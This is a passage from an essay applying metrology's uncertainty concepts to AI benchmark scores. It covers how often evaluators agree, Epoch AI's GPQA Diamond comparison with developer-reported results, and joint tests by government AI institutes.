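This record shows that metrology's norms are demanding and that metrologists themselves often fail to meet them, so their 95 percent intervals can't be assumed to contain the truth 95 percent of the time. But the shortfall in chemistry, a factor of 1.5 to 2, remains after laboratories have added up the components of uncertainty they know about, whereas most AI error bars include only one component. An evaluator who published a full uncertainty budget should still expect it to be somewhat too small.

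Shlyakhter suggests widening intervals by a default factor based on past errors. Because this factor is estimated from data, it is closer to a Type B evaluation than to the arbitrary "safe" uncertainty that JCGM rejects. AI evaluators do not yet have enough repeated measurements to estimate such a factor.

Regular comparisons probably reduce disagreement. Six leading national laboratories disagreed much less often when they compared physical standards such as mass and length, which Bailey attributes to shared methods and frequent comparison. Even in these comparisons, roughly 0.1 percent of results would be expected to differ by more than five standard uncertainties, over a thousand times the rate under a normal distribution. Large disagreements were again common when the same laboratories carried out chemical analyses.

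### How often two parties report the same score

In the database of public AI evaluation results that Reuel and colleagues compiled, 98.2 percent of 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark have results from only one party, so nobody can calculate z for them. The database also often lacks the settings used to produce a score.

For the remaining 1.8 percent, or about 900 combinations, the database flags scores from different parties that differ by more than a 5 percent threshold. It flagged 7.2 percent of these combinations. Among 181 groups of results in which several organisations reported the same metric, 94 (52 percent) exceeded the threshold. The two percentages have different denominators, and neither is a good estimate of how often evaluators disagree in general.

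The threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores sampling error, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose it means 5 percentage points, and two evaluators each run a model once on the same items with identical settings. The model averages 70 percent, and half of the variance is run variance, as Wang found to be typical. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the two scores would differ by more than 5 points about 55 percent of the time. This would happen about 13 percent of the time on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, and practically never on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. A flag is therefore strong evidence of a real difference on MMLU but may be noise on a short competition.

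The combinations with several reporters are also not a random sample. Popular models and benchmarks attract more evaluators, and someone may repeat a test because the first score looked odd. Some of the divergence could come from errors in matching names. For example, if the database lists "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as the same model when they are different, two correct scores would look inconsistent.

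### What evaluators with the same items share

Two laboratories that measure the same steel bar usually make independent errors, but two evaluators who run the same benchmark share some error because they use the same items. If the items happen to suit the model, both scores will overestimate its general ability by the same amount, and the difference between the scores will not show this error.

For correlated results, Bailey gives a version of the formula for z that subtracts twice the covariance under the square root. Here the covariance is v(items)/n, the part of the squared standard error that comes from the choice of items. It cancels the item part of both uncertainties. If the evaluators use the same setup, with K₁ and K₂ runs per item, what remains is

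u²(x₁ − x₂) = (v(runs)/n) × (1/K₁ + 1/K₂)

The model in the earlier example scores 90 percent on 198 items, solving 80 percent of them every time and the rest half the time. If each evaluator averages five runs, the published standard errors should be 1.6 points. Combining them in the usual way gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference, but the correct figure is 1.0. With the correct figure, a 3-point gap between the two evaluators has a z of 3.0 instead of 1.3.

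Published item-sampling intervals make disagreements between evaluators who used the same items look less serious than they are. If their scores differ by more than variation between runs can explain, the evaluators must have used different prompts, harnesses, graders or model versions, or one of them made a mistake.

### Developers' scores on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with published scores for eight models, using the best model it had tested from each company. Seven of the published scores came from the developers. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed.

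| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error of Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
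| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by its standard error and found that every result was between −1 and 1. It concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically, at least on this benchmark.

The scores agree better than independent measurements should. If both sides had made independent errors of the size that Epoch AI states, the root mean square difference would have been about 1.4 of its standard errors, but it is 0.6. This would be expected if both sides used the same questions and the standard errors mostly reflect the choice of questions. Run variance is a better basis for comparison. If it makes up half of the total variance, it would produce a standard deviation of about 2.2 points for a single run at 75 percent accuracy. The typical difference in the table is 1.7 points, so there is no sign of dark uncertainty.

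But Epoch AI's test could have missed a moderate bias. With these standard errors, a developer's score had to be about 4 to 6 points higher than Epoch AI's for the difference to count as significant. Six of the seven developers' own scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven average 1.1 points higher. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence that developers tend to report higher scores.

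GPQA Diamond needs hardly any harness, so evaluators' good agreement on it doesn't show that they would agree as well on agent tests. The comparison also includes no models newer than GPT-5 and its contemporaries.

### Three institutes test one model

The nearest AI equivalent of an interlaboratory comparison took place in October and November 2024, when government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results. All three ran GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. They recorded their settings and met weekly to compare results.

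The network does not define its ± values, but they match the item-sampling standard error for the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set and the 11,873 questions in SQuAD2.0's public development set. Singapore's scores have no ± values, so the Birge ratios below use standard errors calculated for them with the same formula.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Birge ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before debugging | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 4.7 |
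| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 1.5 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 13 |

On GSM8K, Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both institutes had put the same eight worked examples in the prompt. The three teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to how software extracted the answers and to limits on output length. The correction raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points. The standard error of the first score would have been 0.8 points, and Singapore could not have told from its own data that this was too small.

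The network describes the updated results as aligned. The British and American scores still differ by 1.6 points, which allows a closer check. Treating the two errors as independent gives

z = 1.6/√(0.6² + 0.5²) = 2.0

which is borderline. But both institutes used the same problems. If run variance makes up half of the total, the standard uncertainty of the difference is 0.56 points and z is 2.8. On the same assumption, the Birge ratio for all three institutes rises from 1.5 to 2.1. So a small difference in setup probably remained. One candidate is the worked examples, since the British institute did not use the set that the other two shared, and those two ended up only 0.2 points apart.

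On SQuAD2.0 the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British and Singaporean teams gave only basic instructions, though Singapore added four examples. The American and British scores differ by 9.4 points, about 19 times the combined standard uncertainty.

None of the three teams made a mistake, and each score is valid as "accuracy with this prompt". As a measurement of how well the model reads, each score has a dark uncertainty of about 4.7 points, the standard deviation between the institutes, which is more than ten times the published standard errors. This figure is rough because it is based on only three results. The institutes were also exploring the effect of prompts, so teams following their usual practice might have got closer scores. Strong models have become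 less sensitive to prompts since 2024, but errors in extracting answers or setting output limits can still happen with any model.

### Later joint exercises

The network's third exercise was much larger. One part, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, tested how well two open models could solve hacking challenges. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia first ran a common baseline to make sure their setups were consistent. The baseline had 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from InterCode, with ten attempts at each. Each institute then changed one setting at a time, such as the temperature, the instructions, the tools or the token limit.

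Most changes had little effect. In a statistical model of all the results, rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, while a higher temperature reduced the success rate of one of the two AI models. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million added almost nothing. This suggests that some settings need only a small entry in the uncertainty budget. However, both AI models solved few of the Cybench tasks, which left little room for their scores to fall.

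The institutes agreed on a baseline in advance, so the exercise measured the effect of chosen settings. It provides less evidence of how much three institutes' results would differ if each had designed its own test. The 2024 results suggest that unplanned differences, such as a faulty answer parser, can matter more than the settings people think to vary.

The other part of the exercise covered leaks of sensitive information and fraud. Singapore ran the main tests, and people from the participating countries graded the agents' behaviour in nine languages. In doubtful cases, some graders insisted on a pass or a fail, while others were more willing to mark the case as impossible to assess. Metrologists would call this variation between operators, and it can arise even when everyone grades output from the same harness.

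In June 2026, institutes in Singapore and South Korea took a more independent approach. They agreed on 12 everyday tasks, the main features of the agent's harness and the grading criteria, but built their test environments separately to see whether this changed the findings (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). In the Korean version, for example, the agent had to call a tool to ask the simulated user a question, while in the Singaporean version the harness alternated between the agent and the user.

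None of the three agents tested was fully correct and fully safe in every task. A general conclusion like this can hold up well across different setups, but twelve tasks are too few to compare scores precisely. For an agent that completes half of them, the item-sampling standard error is 14 percentage points. Run variance could also hide a substantial difference between the two environments, unless each institute repeated every task many times.

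### When agreement is weak evidence

In a good interlaboratory comparison, no participant knows the expected value or the other laboratories' results. AI evaluators usually know the developer's score before they start. The network behind the 2024 test, now the AAIMES Network, advises them in its best-practice document to check early results against published scores and investigate substantial discrepancies. This is a sensible way to find faults, such as a provider serving a degraded version of the model.

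An evaluator who looks for bugs only when a score differs from the developer's will tend to fix the errors that cause disagreement and leave those that happen to produce the expected score, which makes later agreement less informative. Bailey found signs of a similar effect in physics, where measurements published close together agree better than those published years apart. Evaluators could avoid much of the problem by finalizing their setup and recording their result before looking at anyone else's, then publishing both this first result and any corrected one. The network partly did this when it printed Singapore's original 89.9 next to the revised figure.

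Even a blind comparison cannot detect an error that all the participants share, such as a mistake in the benchmark's answer key. The Birge ratio could be close to 1, or below it, even if every score were wrong. Finding such an error requires a different check, such as having experts review the key or testing the same ability with new questions.
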